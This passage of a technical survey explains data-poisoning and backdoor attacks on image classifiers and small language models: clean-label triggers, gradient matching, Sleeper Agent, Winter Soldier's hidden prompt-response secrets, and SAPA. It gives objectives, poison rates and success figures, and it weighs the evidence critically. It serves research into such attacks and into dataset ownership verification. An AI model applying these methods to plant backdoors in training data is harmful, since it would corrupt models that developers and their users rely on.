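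The two-weight model shows how far the features have to shift. Let the altered image have class signal $x_1 = s$, where $s = -1$ is the unaltered image. Training fits it at $w_2 = -1 - s$, and a triggered input from class +1 then scores $1 + w_2 = -s$. Halving the signal ($s = -0.5$) leaves that score at 0.5, still on the correct side, and erasing it ($s = 0$) gives a tie. The prediction flips only when $s$ is positive, which means the features the model uses point to the wrong class. Training has to give the trigger enough weight to override contrary features, because triggered inputs will contain such features in use.

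Experiments with random noise are consistent with this explanation. Adding a little noise to the poisoned images made the attack more effective, but adding enough to wipe out their features made it ineffective. Turner and colleagues suggest that a model can fit a featureless image by weakly associating the trigger with the label, and that this association is then outweighed by the clear features of a normal test image. They give the same explanation for why the generated images, which tended to be blurry, worked less well.

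With 75 altered images, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate was above 50% for half of the target classes. Clean accuracy was 92% with data augmentation (random crops and flips during training) and 87% without it. The attack had no apparent effect on either figure unless it poisoned every image in the target class. In that case, the model relied completely on the trigger and misclassified every image in the class that lacked it.

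A visible corner patch would still reveal the attack, and augmentation defeated it because crops and flips removed or moved the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore put the pattern in all four corners and made it fainter, so that it changed pixel values by 16. An inspector would see a slightly distorted bird, correctly labelled, with faint marks in the corners. This version needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. For every class where the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, showing the trained model the full-strength pattern raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

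They also measured the loss on the poisoned images throughout training. With the trigger it was as low as on clean images, and often much lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high from start to finish, even though the labels were correct and the model was accurate on other images. This is fairly direct evidence that the model used the trigger in place of the natural features. (Some defences look for examples that a model learns unusually fast, which a later section covers.)

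The attacker in the main experiments has no control over training but knows the architecture, the training procedure and the distribution of the data. When Turner and colleagues crafted the images using a model with a different architecture and training dataset, the attack was weaker but still much more effective than stamping alone.

### Choosing images that are already hard

Later clean-label attacks often select hard images instead of creating them. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) start with an existing criterion, the number of times a model switches from the right answer to a wrong one on an image during a preliminary training run. They combine it with a preference for images that the model confuses with many different classes.

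The table shows their attack success rates on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisons 1% of the images, all with correct labels. The last trigger slightly reduces the number of shades of blue, which is very hard to see.

| Trigger | Random images (%) | Existing criterion (%) | Best new selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped patch | 37.24 | 71.74 | 82.13 |
| Blended pattern | 53.41 | 71.05 | 84.88 |
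| Fewer shades of blue | 1.37 | 74.39 | 82.54 |

Clean accuracy was between 94% and 95% in all of these cases. Most of the improvement comes from the existing criterion, so the main finding is how much the results depend on which images the attacker poisons. The attacker needs access to much of the training data to choose these images.

Wu and colleagues also use selection to hide the trigger, putting a black patch on images that are already dark in that spot. For a blended pattern, they shift the strength from green to blue, to which the eye is less sensitive. An inspector would find neither a wrong label nor an obvious mark. But the attacker still needs more poisoned images when the labels are correct. A poison rate of 1% in CIFAR-10 is 500 images, a tenth of the target class, whereas 75 were enough with false labels.

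### Three factors that speed up learning

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied what makes a backdoor easy to learn by introducing the poison gradually. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $P$ the poisoned examples and $L$ the loss on a set of examples. They train

$$\theta^*(\beta) = \arg\min_\theta\; L(D,\theta) + \beta L(P,\theta) + \lambda\Omega(\theta)$$

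where $\Omega$ penalises large weights and $\beta$ rises from 0 (no poison) to 1 (full poison). The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against $\beta$. The faster it falls, the more vulnerable the model. Its slope at the start is

$$\frac{dL(T)}{d\beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0} = -\nabla L(T)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(P)$$

where $T$ is the set of triggered test inputs, with the attacker's labels, and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss including the penalty. This generalises the earlier formula for how far poison moves a minimum. The loss on triggered inputs falls quickly when the poisoned examples and the triggered test inputs pull the parameters in the same direction and the curvature in that direction is low. A larger $\lambda$ adds curvature everywhere and slows the backdoor down.

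Most of the experiments used classifiers with convex training problems, such as support vector machines and logistic regression, on pairs of classes with 1,500 training images. Cinà and colleagues used false labels throughout and varied the poison rate (1%, 10% and 20%), the size or visibility of the trigger, and the model's complexity, mainly by changing $\lambda$. The curve became steeper with more poison, a larger or more visible trigger, and a more complex model. In the linear classifiers, the weights grew as the model learned the backdoor, just as the weight vector in the two-weight model grows from length 1 to 2.24.

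At some settings, a model was accurate on clean images but learned the backdoor poorly. For support vector machines with a curved decision boundary, these settings combined a strong penalty with a smooth boundary. Stronger triggers left fewer such settings.

For neural networks the evidence is thinner. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 on ten classes of photographs.

| Network and training length | Attack success at 5% poison (%) | Attack success at 15% poison (%) | Clean accuracy at 5% poison (%) |
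|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 epochs | 41.63 | 88.04 | 95.88 |
| ResNet-18, 50 epochs | 52.56 | 88.93 | 97.37 |
| ResNet-50, 10 epochs | 71.97 | 94.40 | 97.81 |
| ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 80.67 | 95.09 | 98.81 |

The pattern agrees with the convex results, but training for longer also gives gradient descent more time to move along a gently sloping direction, so the number of epochs (passes through the training data) is a poor measure of complexity. The network that resisted the backdoor best was also the least accurate. Cinà and colleagues had to approximate the slope, because the exact formula is unstable for deep networks. The slope hardly differed between the networks. With the smallest step, it was above 0.99 (on a scale from −1 to 1) in all eight cases, while attack success ranged from 42% to 95%.

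### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

Cinà and colleagues enlarged the trigger in both the training and test images. In 2026, Flynn and colleagues found that attack success declines when the attacker strengthens only the training trigger, so the two results are compatible. In the two-weight model with weight decay, a trigger with the same strength $a$ in training and at test time changes the score by $aw_2$, which keeps growing with $a$. If the test strength is fixed, the change is proportional to $w_2$, which peaks and then falls as the training strength increases.

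The theory, which concerns linear classifiers, assumes that the number of input features $p$ and the number of training examples $n$ are both large and of similar size. The poison rate must be below one half, and the trigger must be almost unrelated to the difference between the class averages, as a random direction in a high-dimensional space would be. Under these conditions, the attack success rate is

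$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h_v - h_\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ is the strength of the test trigger, $h_v$ and $h_\mu$ are how strongly the learned weights respond to the trigger and to the true class signal, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores. As the training trigger gets stronger, $h_v$ rises and then falls, while $h_\mu$ rises towards its value in a clean model. Both effects eventually work against the attacker. For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that $h_v$ has only one peak. For logistic regression, their proof does not rule out several, but it shows that $h_v$ eventually shrinks at least as fast as $\log\alpha/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the training strength.

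The rise in clean accuracy depends on limited data. The theory predicts that when the number of examples $n$ far exceeds the number of features $p$, clean accuracy levels off once the trigger is strong. When $p$ and $n$ are comparable, the learned weights contain noise from the finite sample, and a stronger class signal stands out better against it. In the CIFAR-10 test, with 3,072 pixel values and about 9,600 training images, this noise accounted for about 20% of the variance of the scores.

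The experiments support the shape of the curves over a limited range of trigger strengths. Flynn and colleagues added a 2×2 patch to the corner of aeroplane images and relabelled them as cars. On the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale, the test trigger shifted values by about 37, and the training trigger shifted them by up to about 110. Attack success was already falling within that range for both logistic regression and the ResNet-18. A full black-and-white stamp like the one in BadNets would be stronger than any trigger they tested.

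Chen and colleagues' 2017 results contain an early sign of the same effect in a deep network with 1,283 classes. When the noise pattern was faint at test time ($\alpha = 0.1$), models trained on the fainter pattern had higher attack success rates at all four poison counts. With 577 poisoned images, the rate was 27.96% for a training ratio of 0.1 and 6.80% for a ratio of 0.2. At a test ratio of 0.5, models trained on the stronger pattern did as well or better. This reversal is consistent with the formula, because a weak test trigger gives $h_v$ less weight relative to $h_\mu$. But the network may also have learned to ignore faint versions of the pattern because it was trained only on stronger ones, and with the Hello Kitty pattern, the better training ratio varied with the poison count.

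## Attacks that craft examples by matching gradients

Every backdoor attack described so far leaves the trigger in the training set, where a careful enough search could find it. An attacker can avoid this by calculating small changes to ordinary, correctly labelled examples so that training on them has the desired effect. These examples need not contain the trigger. The earliest attacks of this kind had no trigger and made a model misclassify one particular image.

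### The attacker's problem

Let $A(\theta)$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when a model with parameters $\theta$ does what the attacker wants. If the aim is to have one image $x_t$ classified as $y_{\text{adv}}$, then $A(\theta) = \ell(F_\theta(x_t), y_{\text{adv}})$. The attacker may add a change $\delta_i$ to each of $n$ training images out of $N$, but must keep their labels and may not shift any pixel value by more than a limit $r$, typically 8 or 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The problem is then

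$$\min_{\delta}\; A\big(\theta^*(\delta)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta) \in \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

and $\delta_i = 0$ for the images the attacker doesn't control. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because one minimisation contains another. The objective has no term for clean accuracy, which the developer's own training looks after.

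The limit $r$ makes the problem hard. Without it, the attacker could turn a training image into a copy of $x_t$ with the label $y_{\text{adv}}$, and a network with spare capacity would memorise it.

To improve $\delta$ by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how $A$ changes with each altered pixel. If $\theta^*$ shifts smoothly with $\delta$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dA}{d\delta} = -\nabla A^{\top} H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta}\nabla L$$

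where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss $L$ at $\theta^*$. Biggio and colleagues could work out the equivalent expression for a support vector machine. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has more than $10^{14}$ entries. In flat directions the curvature is close to zero, and the inverse becomes enormous or doesn't exist. The smoothness assumption also fails, because a deep network has many minima and the random starting point helps decide which one training reaches.

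The attacker could instead treat training as one long calculation and differentiate through every step. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training its small image classifiers takes about 100,000 steps. Numerical errors grow with each step, and the result would fit only one starting point and one order of the examples, neither of which the attacker knows. The paper reports that Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiated through 60 to 200 steps in 2017. Their attack worked on simple models but not on deep networks, and they concluded that neural networks might be more resistant to poisoning than other models.

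The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the other methods of crafting poison as heuristic approaches to this problem. They differ mainly in how much of the developer's training they take into account.

### Feature collision

The simplest approximation assumes that most of the network never changes. This is realistic in transfer learning, where a developer freezes all but the last layer of a network someone else trained and retrains that layer on new data. The frozen layers turn each image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, its features, and the last layer draws a linear boundary between the classes in this feature space.

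Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked this arrangement with a single image. Their attacker knows the pretrained network and its weights but not the developer's training data. The attacker picks a target image $t$, say a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class it should be mistaken for, say a dog, and computes

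$$p = \arg\min_x\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The first term gives $p$ nearly the same features as the fish, and the second keeps it looking like the dog, so a human labels it "dog". When the developer retrains the last layer, the boundary has to move to put $p$ on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too because its features are so similar.

Shafahi and colleagues repeated the attack 1,099 times on a dog-or-fish classifier, each time with a different target and one poisoned image among 1,801. It succeeded every time, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. The decision boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees. They note that the attack always succeeded partly because the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every example, including the poisoned one.

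The attack fails when the developer retrains all the layers. In a CIFAR-10 test with one poisoned frog image meant to get an aeroplane classified as a frog, the decision boundary hardly moved. Training instead changed the early layers so that the poisoned image had frog features again, while the aeroplane's features stayed close to those of other aeroplanes. The attack had relied on a flaw in the original features that made the two images look similar to the model, and training on the poisoned image corrected it.

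To keep the poisoned images close to the target in the network's features, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 base images before optimising them. The attack made networks mistake a target bird for a dog about 60% of the time. These networks started from pretrained weights and trained for 10 more epochs at a very small step size, so their features could not change much. When Huang and colleagues tried feature collision on networks trained from random starting weights, it failed at every poison rate they tested.

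### Looking two steps ahead

Huang and colleagues went back to the bilevel problem and kept a small piece of the inner training. Starting from a surrogate's parameters $\theta_0$, they take two ordinary training steps on a mix of clean and poisoned data,

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta\nabla L(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \eta\nabla L(\theta_1),$$

then calculate how $A(\theta_2)$ depends on each poisoned pixel and adjust the pixels to lower it. The altered images are therefore ones that push the model in the attacker's direction two steps later. Taking so few steps seems crude, but they cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the approximation error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and argue that long look-aheads fit the poison too closely to one particular run.

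Poison crafted on a single surrogate at one moment of its training also failed on a network that started from different random weights. The attack therefore used 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training, and averaged the attacker's loss over all of them. After every update to the poison, each surrogate trained for one more epoch on clean data, and any that reached the end of the schedule restarted from new random weights.

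In the tests, the attacker could alter the data but not the training process. The attacker could shift pixel values by up to 8 and change the colours slightly. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. This was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. Plots of the features in a fine-tuned model showed that training had moved the target's features across the decision boundary. The poisoned images did not collide with the target in feature space.

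Huang and colleagues' method takes a lot of computation, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) converted into epochs of ordinary training in *Witches' Brew*. Each of 60 updates requires three passes over the data (two look-ahead steps and one clean epoch) for each of 24 surrogates. They double this to allow for differentiating through the steps, which gives 8,640 epochs. They add 253 epochs of pretraining for a total of 8,893, though the pretraining sum, 0 + 1 + … + 23, is 276, which would make the total 8,916. Huang and colleagues trained each victim for 200 epochs, so crafting one set of poison takes about as much computation as training 44 victims. For a small network on CIFAR-10, this was about 6 GPU-hours. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Geiping and colleagues estimate more than 500 GPU-days.

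### Matching the direction of the gradient

A much cheaper method follows from looking only one step ahead. Suppose the model is at $\theta$ and training takes a step of size $\eta$ along the gradient $g$ of the training loss. To first order, the attacker's loss becomes

$$A(\theta - \eta g) \approx A(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla A(\theta),\, g\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle \nabla A, g\rangle$ is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the attacker's gradient has length 2, the training gradient has length 0.5, and the cosine is 0.3, the inner product is 0.3. A training step of size 0.1 then changes the attacker's loss by about −0.03. If those numbers stayed the same for 100 steps, the loss would fall by about 3, which would raise the model's probability for the attacker's label from 1% to about 20%. The developer never computes $A$,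 but each training step lowers it whenever the cosine is positive and the step is small.

The attacker therefore wants the poisoned images to produce a gradient that points the same way as $\nabla A$. Geiping and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla A(\theta),\, \nabla L_p(\theta)\rangle}{\|\nabla A(\theta)\|\;\|\nabla L_p(\theta)\|}$$

where $L_p$ is, as before, the average loss on the poisoned examples. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. It ignores their lengths, which vary greatly over the course of training. When they matched the full vectors, lengths included, the success rate in one test fell from 91% to 61%, although for very narrow networks matching the full vectors worked better.

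The attacker trains or downloads one clean model and keeps its parameters fixed. They then pick images whose true class is $y_{\text{adv}}$, apply small random changes, and adjust those changes for 250 steps to lower $\mathcal{B}$, trimming any that exceed $r$. They run this procedure eight times, each from different random changes, and keep the set with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. The calculation doesn't use the clean images, which makes it much faster than MetaPoison.

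The gradient-matching objective is closely related to the formulas for the exact problem. It uses the same two gradients as the initial slope of Cinà and colleagues' backdoor learning curve but omits the inverse Hessian. The poison's gradient pushes the model away from good parameters. This complements Lu and colleagues' gradient canceling, where the poison's gradient holds the model at bad ones.

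### What the descent condition guarantees

Geiping and colleagues prove that a training step of size $\eta$ lowers the attacker's loss if

$$\eta\,\Lambda < c\,\cos\gamma\;\frac{\|\nabla A(\theta)\|}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}$$

for some constant $c < 1$. Here $\gamma$ is the angle between the attacker's gradient and the gradient of the training loss, and $\Lambda$ limits how quickly the attacker's gradient can change from one point to another, which amounts to a cap on the curvature of $A$. (The main text of the paper prints the ratio of lengths upside down; the proof in its appendix has this form.) In the numerical example, the right-hand side is $c \times 0.3 \times 4$, or at most 1.2. A step size of 0.1 is therefore safe for the attacker as long as $\Lambda$ is below about 12. If the curvature is higher, the step may overshoot.

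If the condition holds at every step of training and, from some point on, the cosine never falls below a fixed positive number, the length of $\nabla A$ shrinks to zero, so training on the altered images leads to a stationary point of the attacker's loss.

This does not guarantee that the attack works. At a stationary point, where the attacker's loss is level, the loss may still be high and the target image still classified correctly. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the full training set, whereas the victim models in the experiments were trained on random mini-batches with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

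The largest gap is the assumption about the cosine. The attacker aligns the gradients only at the clean surrogate's parameters, but the victim starts from different parameters and passes through thousands of others during training. The condition also involves the gradient of the whole training loss, and the attacker influences only the poisoned share of it. At a low poison rate, opposing gradients from clean images can outweigh those from poisoned images, at least until late in training, when the clean gradients are small.

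The evidence for the method is empirical. Geiping and colleagues tracked the average cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and the mini-batch gradients while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Early in training, the similarity was positive with or without poison. Later, it stayed positive in the poisoned model but turned negative in the clean one, where ordinary training works against the attacker.

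### Results against a single image

For each test on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target image and classes and trained eight new victim models on each poisoned dataset. The attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting weights or the order of the training examples. The next section covers attacks on unknown architectures. The table compares crafting methods at a poison rate of 1%. The limit $r$ was 32 for the small network and 16 for the ResNet-18, except that MetaPoison used 16 for both.

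| Method | Success, 6-layer network (%) | Success, ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.50 | 1.25 |
| MetaPoison | 35.00 | 42.50 |
| Gradient matching | 86.25 | 90.00 |

Feature collision works about half the time on the shallow network and hardly ever on the deeper one. The shallow-network result conflicts with the complete failure that Huang and colleagues reported, and the looser pixel limit may explain the disagreement. Clean accuracy differed by no more than about 0.2 points between poisoned and clean models.

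The attack's success depends heavily on data augmentation and the limit on pixel changes. When the victim used augmentation and the attacker ignored it, success fell to 32.5%. Applying random crops and flips while crafting the poison brought it back to 91.25%. On the benchmark from *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, which limits pixel shifts to 8, gradient matching with one surrogate succeeded in 45 of 100 cases on a ResNet-18. The earlier attacks in that comparison, including feature collision and the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, never succeeded.

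On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with a poison rate of 0.05% and a perturbation limit of 8. Crafting the poison started from a publicly available pretrained model and took less than four GPU-hours. The success rate comes from only ten targets, with one victim model for each, so the true rate could be quite different.

The poison rate also understates how much of a class the attacker must alter. The poisoned images all come from one class, and each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes holds about 0.1% of the data, so a rate of 0.05% means altering about half the images in that class. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 1% means altering only a tenth of a class. An attacker who can only post a few pictures online controls far less data than the ImageNet attack requires. However, further tests suggest that the attack can still work after some of the poison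 is lost. When Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the victim's training data, clean and poisoned alike, the attack succeeded in all five runs, and with 70% removed it succeeded in three of five.

(Differentially private training, which caps gradients and adds noise to them, weakens the attack at a large cost in accuracy. The section on detecting poisoned examples deals with it.)

### A trigger that never appears in the training data

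Gradient matching against one image is a targeted attack, not a backdoor, so the attacker can't reuse the result on other images. Adding targets lowers the success rate for each one, because the same poison has to work for all of them. At a poison rate of 1%, the success rate was 90% with one target, 65% per target with two, and 36% per target with four. Geiping and colleagues note that randomly chosen targets have little in common apart from their class, so the poison has to match each gradient more or less separately.

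Images that share a trigger do have something in common. In Sleeper Agent, the data-only attack whose small effect on clean accuracy came up in the first section, Souri and colleagues keep the cosine objective and change the attacker's loss. They take $K$ training images from a source class, add the trigger patch $p$ to each, and average the loss for the attacker's label $y^t$:

$$A(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\big(F_\theta(x_k + p),\, y^t\big)$$

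The attacker keeps the patched images private and uses them to calculate $\nabla A$, then alters images of the target class so that their gradient points the same way. If the source class is dogs and the target class is cats, the published data contain slightly altered images of cats, labelled "cat", without the patch. A model trained on them should classify ordinary dogs correctly but classify dogs with the patch as cats.

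This would not work in the two-weight model, where an example with $x_2 = 0$ contributes nothing to the slope along $w_2$, so the only way to imitate the gradient of a triggered input is to include the trigger. In a deep network, however, each parameter's gradient depends on activity in many layers, and two images that look quite different can produce gradients that point in roughly the same direction. The attacker has to rely on this because of the pixel limit. Without that limit, the best poison would presumably be a patched dog labelled "cat", as in BadNets.

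Cosine matching alone produced a weak backdoor, and most of the paper's contribution is in strengthening it. The table shows attack success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and each pixel changed by at most 16.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the bottom right corner | 19.25 |
| Patch in random positions | 33.95 |
| Random positions, surrogate retrained | 59.42 |
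| Random positions, images selected | 63.49 |
| All three | 85.27 |

Selection means poisoning the target-class images with the largest gradients on the clean surrogate. These are mostly images that the model finds hard, like those in the earlier clean-label attacks. Retraining addresses the gap in the descent argument, which is that poison optimised against a clean model is aligned at parameter settings that a victim trained on the poison will not pass through. Souri and colleagues therefore pause crafting four times to retrain the surrogate on the current poisoned data, then continue from its new parameters. They found that the cosine during the victim's training was much higher with selection and retraining than without.

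The attack's success rate falls as the number of poisoned images decreases, from 85.27% with 500 images (1% of the training set) to 49.76% with 100 (0.2%) and 24.71% with 50 (0.1%). Lowering the limit on pixel changes from 16 to 8 makes the changes much harder to see, but reduces the success rate with 500 poisoned images to 37.32%.

The success rate counts only patched images from the one source class, so this backdoor is narrower than one that works on any image. The patch is also large, covering 8×8 pixels of a 32×32 image, and a 6×6 patch succeeded only 65% of the time even with a looser pixel limit. Souri and colleagues report success above 95% in most trials of the full attack, so the 85% average implies that some trials had much lower success rates. They link this variation to the choice of classes, since some contain large objects that dominate the image even with the patch.

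They also ran the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues on the same pairs of classes, with its trigger faded to fit the limit of 16. It succeeded 2.78% of the time on a ResNet-18, compared with 78.84% for Sleeper Agent. The comparison favours Sleeper Agent, which was designed for that limit, but it shows that fading a visible trigger is a poor substitute for designing an attack around the limit.

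On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned and a limit of 16, the attack success rate was 44% for a ResNet-18 and 41% for MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for phones. Without retraining, the ResNet-18 figure was 22%. These rates are lower than the 80% for a single image, but this attack is harder because it has to work on patched images the attacker has never seen. Clean accuracy was 67.84% for the poisoned ResNet-18 and 69.76% for the clean one; for MobileNetV2, it was 68.60% poisoned and 71.88% clean. These gaps are much larger than on CIFAR-10, but they may not be entirely due to the poison. The clean figures seem to come from the public pretrained models that Souri and colleagues started from, which other people had trained with a different recipe.

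### Text crafted by its gradient

The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues contain both the trigger phrase and the gibberish it should produce. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a language model can learn a response to a prompt when neither appears in its training data. Their aim was defensive, to let the owner of a dataset plant a secret in it and later test whether someone else's model was trained on that dataset. A malicious data supplier could use the same mechanism. *Winter Soldier* adapts its method from *Data Taggants* (2024), which uses gradient matching to mark image datasets for the same purpose. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) applies the *Data Taggants* method to audio.

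The secret is a prompt $x^s$ of 256 random tokens and a response $y^s$ of one, five or ten random tokens. For a poison text $x^p$, the objective to maximise is

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta[-\log p_\theta(y^s \mid x^s)],\; \nabla_\theta[-\log p_\theta(x^p)]\big)$$

The first is the gradient of the loss on the secret response, and the second is the gradient from training on the poison text. Witches' Brew uses the same objective, but with a target image in place of the secret.

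An attacker can't adjust a token slightly, the way they can brighten a pixel, and there are too many combinations of tokens to try them all. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore replace each token of the poison text with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. They feed the model a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The cosine then varies smoothly with the probabilities, so they can improve it by gradient descent. Finally, they draw actual tokens from the probabilities.

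They inserted the resulting texts at random points in the training data of models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each model trained from a new random start on 5 or 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which were poison. One test used a rate of 0.003%, or 150,000 tokens out of every 5 billion.

To test for the secret, the owner gives the model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's $\ell$ most likely next tokens. The response is random, so for a model that wasn't trained on the poison, each token matches with probability $\ell/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. With $\ell = 20$ and $V = 49{,}136$, that is about 1 in 2,500. The number of matches then gives a p-value, the probability that such a model would produce at least that many by chance.

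For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with four secrets and five-token responses, the p-value was about $10^{-55}$. A control using random sequences that each contained one token of the prompt and one of the response gave a p-value of about 0.002. The crafted texts therefore do more than teach the model that certain tokens occur together. The larger models learned the secrets more easily, and scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly.

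A p-value of $10^{-55}$ is overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the data, but it is not an attack success rate. A model with 17 of the 20 secret tokens in its top 20 predictions would score about $3 \times 10^{-55}$, even if it never ranked any of them first. The test also gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the response before checking the next one. Bouaziz and colleagues show an example in which the model writes out the secret response after the secret prompt and not after ordinary or random ones, but they don't report how often this happens, which is the figure an attacker would care about. Putting the secret directly into the training data was the most effective way to teach it.

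The method is also demanding to use, because it requires the victim's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a pretrained surrogate and, in the main tests, the victim's architecture. The surrogates were trained on 20 billion tokens, or 100 billion for the smallest size, which is two to twenty times as much text as the victims were trained on. All the victims were small and briefly trained by current standards, and none went through the later stages of training that turn a language model into an assistant.

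The poison is also easy to spot. The objective rewards only the direction of the gradient, so the resulting texts are strings of unrelated word fragments. A standard quality classifier, of the kind developers use to clean web text, marked all of them as low quality. An attacker would need to add a constraint that keeps the text readable, as the pixel limit does for images. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test how much of the effect would remain with such a constraint.

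## Why crafted examples work or fail on a newly trained model

Poison crafted on a surrogate model has to work on a victim model that starts from different random weights, trains on the mini-batches in a different order, and may have a different architecture.

### Many inner minima

Because a deep network has many minima, the same poison gives a whole range of values for the attacker's loss $A$, one for each minimum that training might reach. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, treat this as a bilevel problem with multiple inner minima. They define the set of models that a developer might end up with as

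$$\Theta_p = \{\theta : L(\theta) \le c\},$$

which contains every parameter setting whose training loss on the poisoned data is below some small number $c$.

Suppose three models in this set give the attacker's label probabilities of 90%, 40% and 1% on the target image. The attacker's loss is then 0.1, 0.9 and 4.6. An attacker whose surrogate is the first model sees only the 0.1 and expects success. Huang and colleagues, who used 24 surrogates, lowered the average, which for these three models is 1.9. He and colleagues aim at the highest value instead:

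$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta_p}\; A(\theta)$$

If this maximum is low, the poison works on every model in the set. Nobody can search the whole set, so the maximum has to be approximated.

### Optimising against the worst nearby model

He and colleagues replace the set with a small ball around one trained model:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\; A(\theta^*+v)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta L(\theta)$$

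The inner maximisation searches for the shift $v$, of length at most $\rho$, that most increases the attacker's loss. The method, called SAPA, therefore concerns the sharpness of the attacker's loss. It is named after sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that applies the same kind of maximum to the training loss instead.

To first order, $A(\theta^*+v) \approx A(\theta^*) + \langle\nabla A, v\rangle$, which is largest when $v$ points along the gradient:

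$$\hat v = \rho\,\frac{\nabla A(\theta^*)}{\|\nabla A(\theta^*)\|}$$

The attacker then holds $\hat v$ fixed and uses $\nabla A(\theta^*+\hat v)$ instead of $\nabla A(\theta^*)$ in the cosine objective. This requires one extra gradient calculation each time the surrogate changes. For example, suppose the gradient over two parameters is $(1, 1)$, and $A$ has curvature 0 along the first and 100 along the second. With $\rho = 0.05$, the gradient at the shifted point is about $(1, 4.5)$. The poison therefore pushes mainly along the second parameter, where a small difference between surrogate and victim would weaken the attack most.

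The ball is tiny because He and colleagues set its radius, $\rho$, to 0.05. A shift of that length, spread evenly over the 11 million parameters of a ResNet-18, changes each parameter by about 0.000015. Networks that start from different random weights are much further apart than that, so the search doesn't reach the other minima that motivated it. Enlarging the ball doesn't solve this. In the single-image attack, success rose from 80.4% at $\rho = 0.05$ to 82.1% at 0.1, but fell to 69.3% at 0.5. The case for SAPA is therefore empirical and depends on whether poison that tolerates small shifts in the weights also tolerates large ones.

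### What SAPA gains

The table gives success rates for poison crafted on a ResNet-18, with 1% of the images altered. The victim models are ResNet-18s trained from new random weights for 160 epochs, and the attacker has no control over their training. The baselines are gradient matching for attacks on a single image and Sleeper Agent for backdoors. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

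| Attack | Data | Pixel limit | Baseline (%) | With SAPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| One image | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 35.4 | 48.4 |
| One image | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 62.1 | 86.8 |
| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 90.9 | 98.1 |
| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 31.5 | 49.3 |
| Backdoor | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 26.7 | 41.8 |

Most of the standard errors are between 2 and 4 points, so the gain for one image at a limit of 16, taken alone, could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for gains in every row, though He and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves. The CIFAR-100 backdoor also assumes a powerful attacker, since 1% of that training set is 500 images, as many as in a whole class.

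For untargeted (indiscriminate) attacks, SAPA builds on a method that alters images so that the alterations alone predict the labels, which lets the model fit the labels without learning much else. SAPA shifts the model's weights before each round of changes to the images. With every CIFAR-10 training image altered, a ResNet-18's test accuracy was 21.2% without SAPA and 10.9% with it, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With 80% altered, the figures were 87.1% and 83.7%, so leaving a fifth of the images clean prevented most of the damage.

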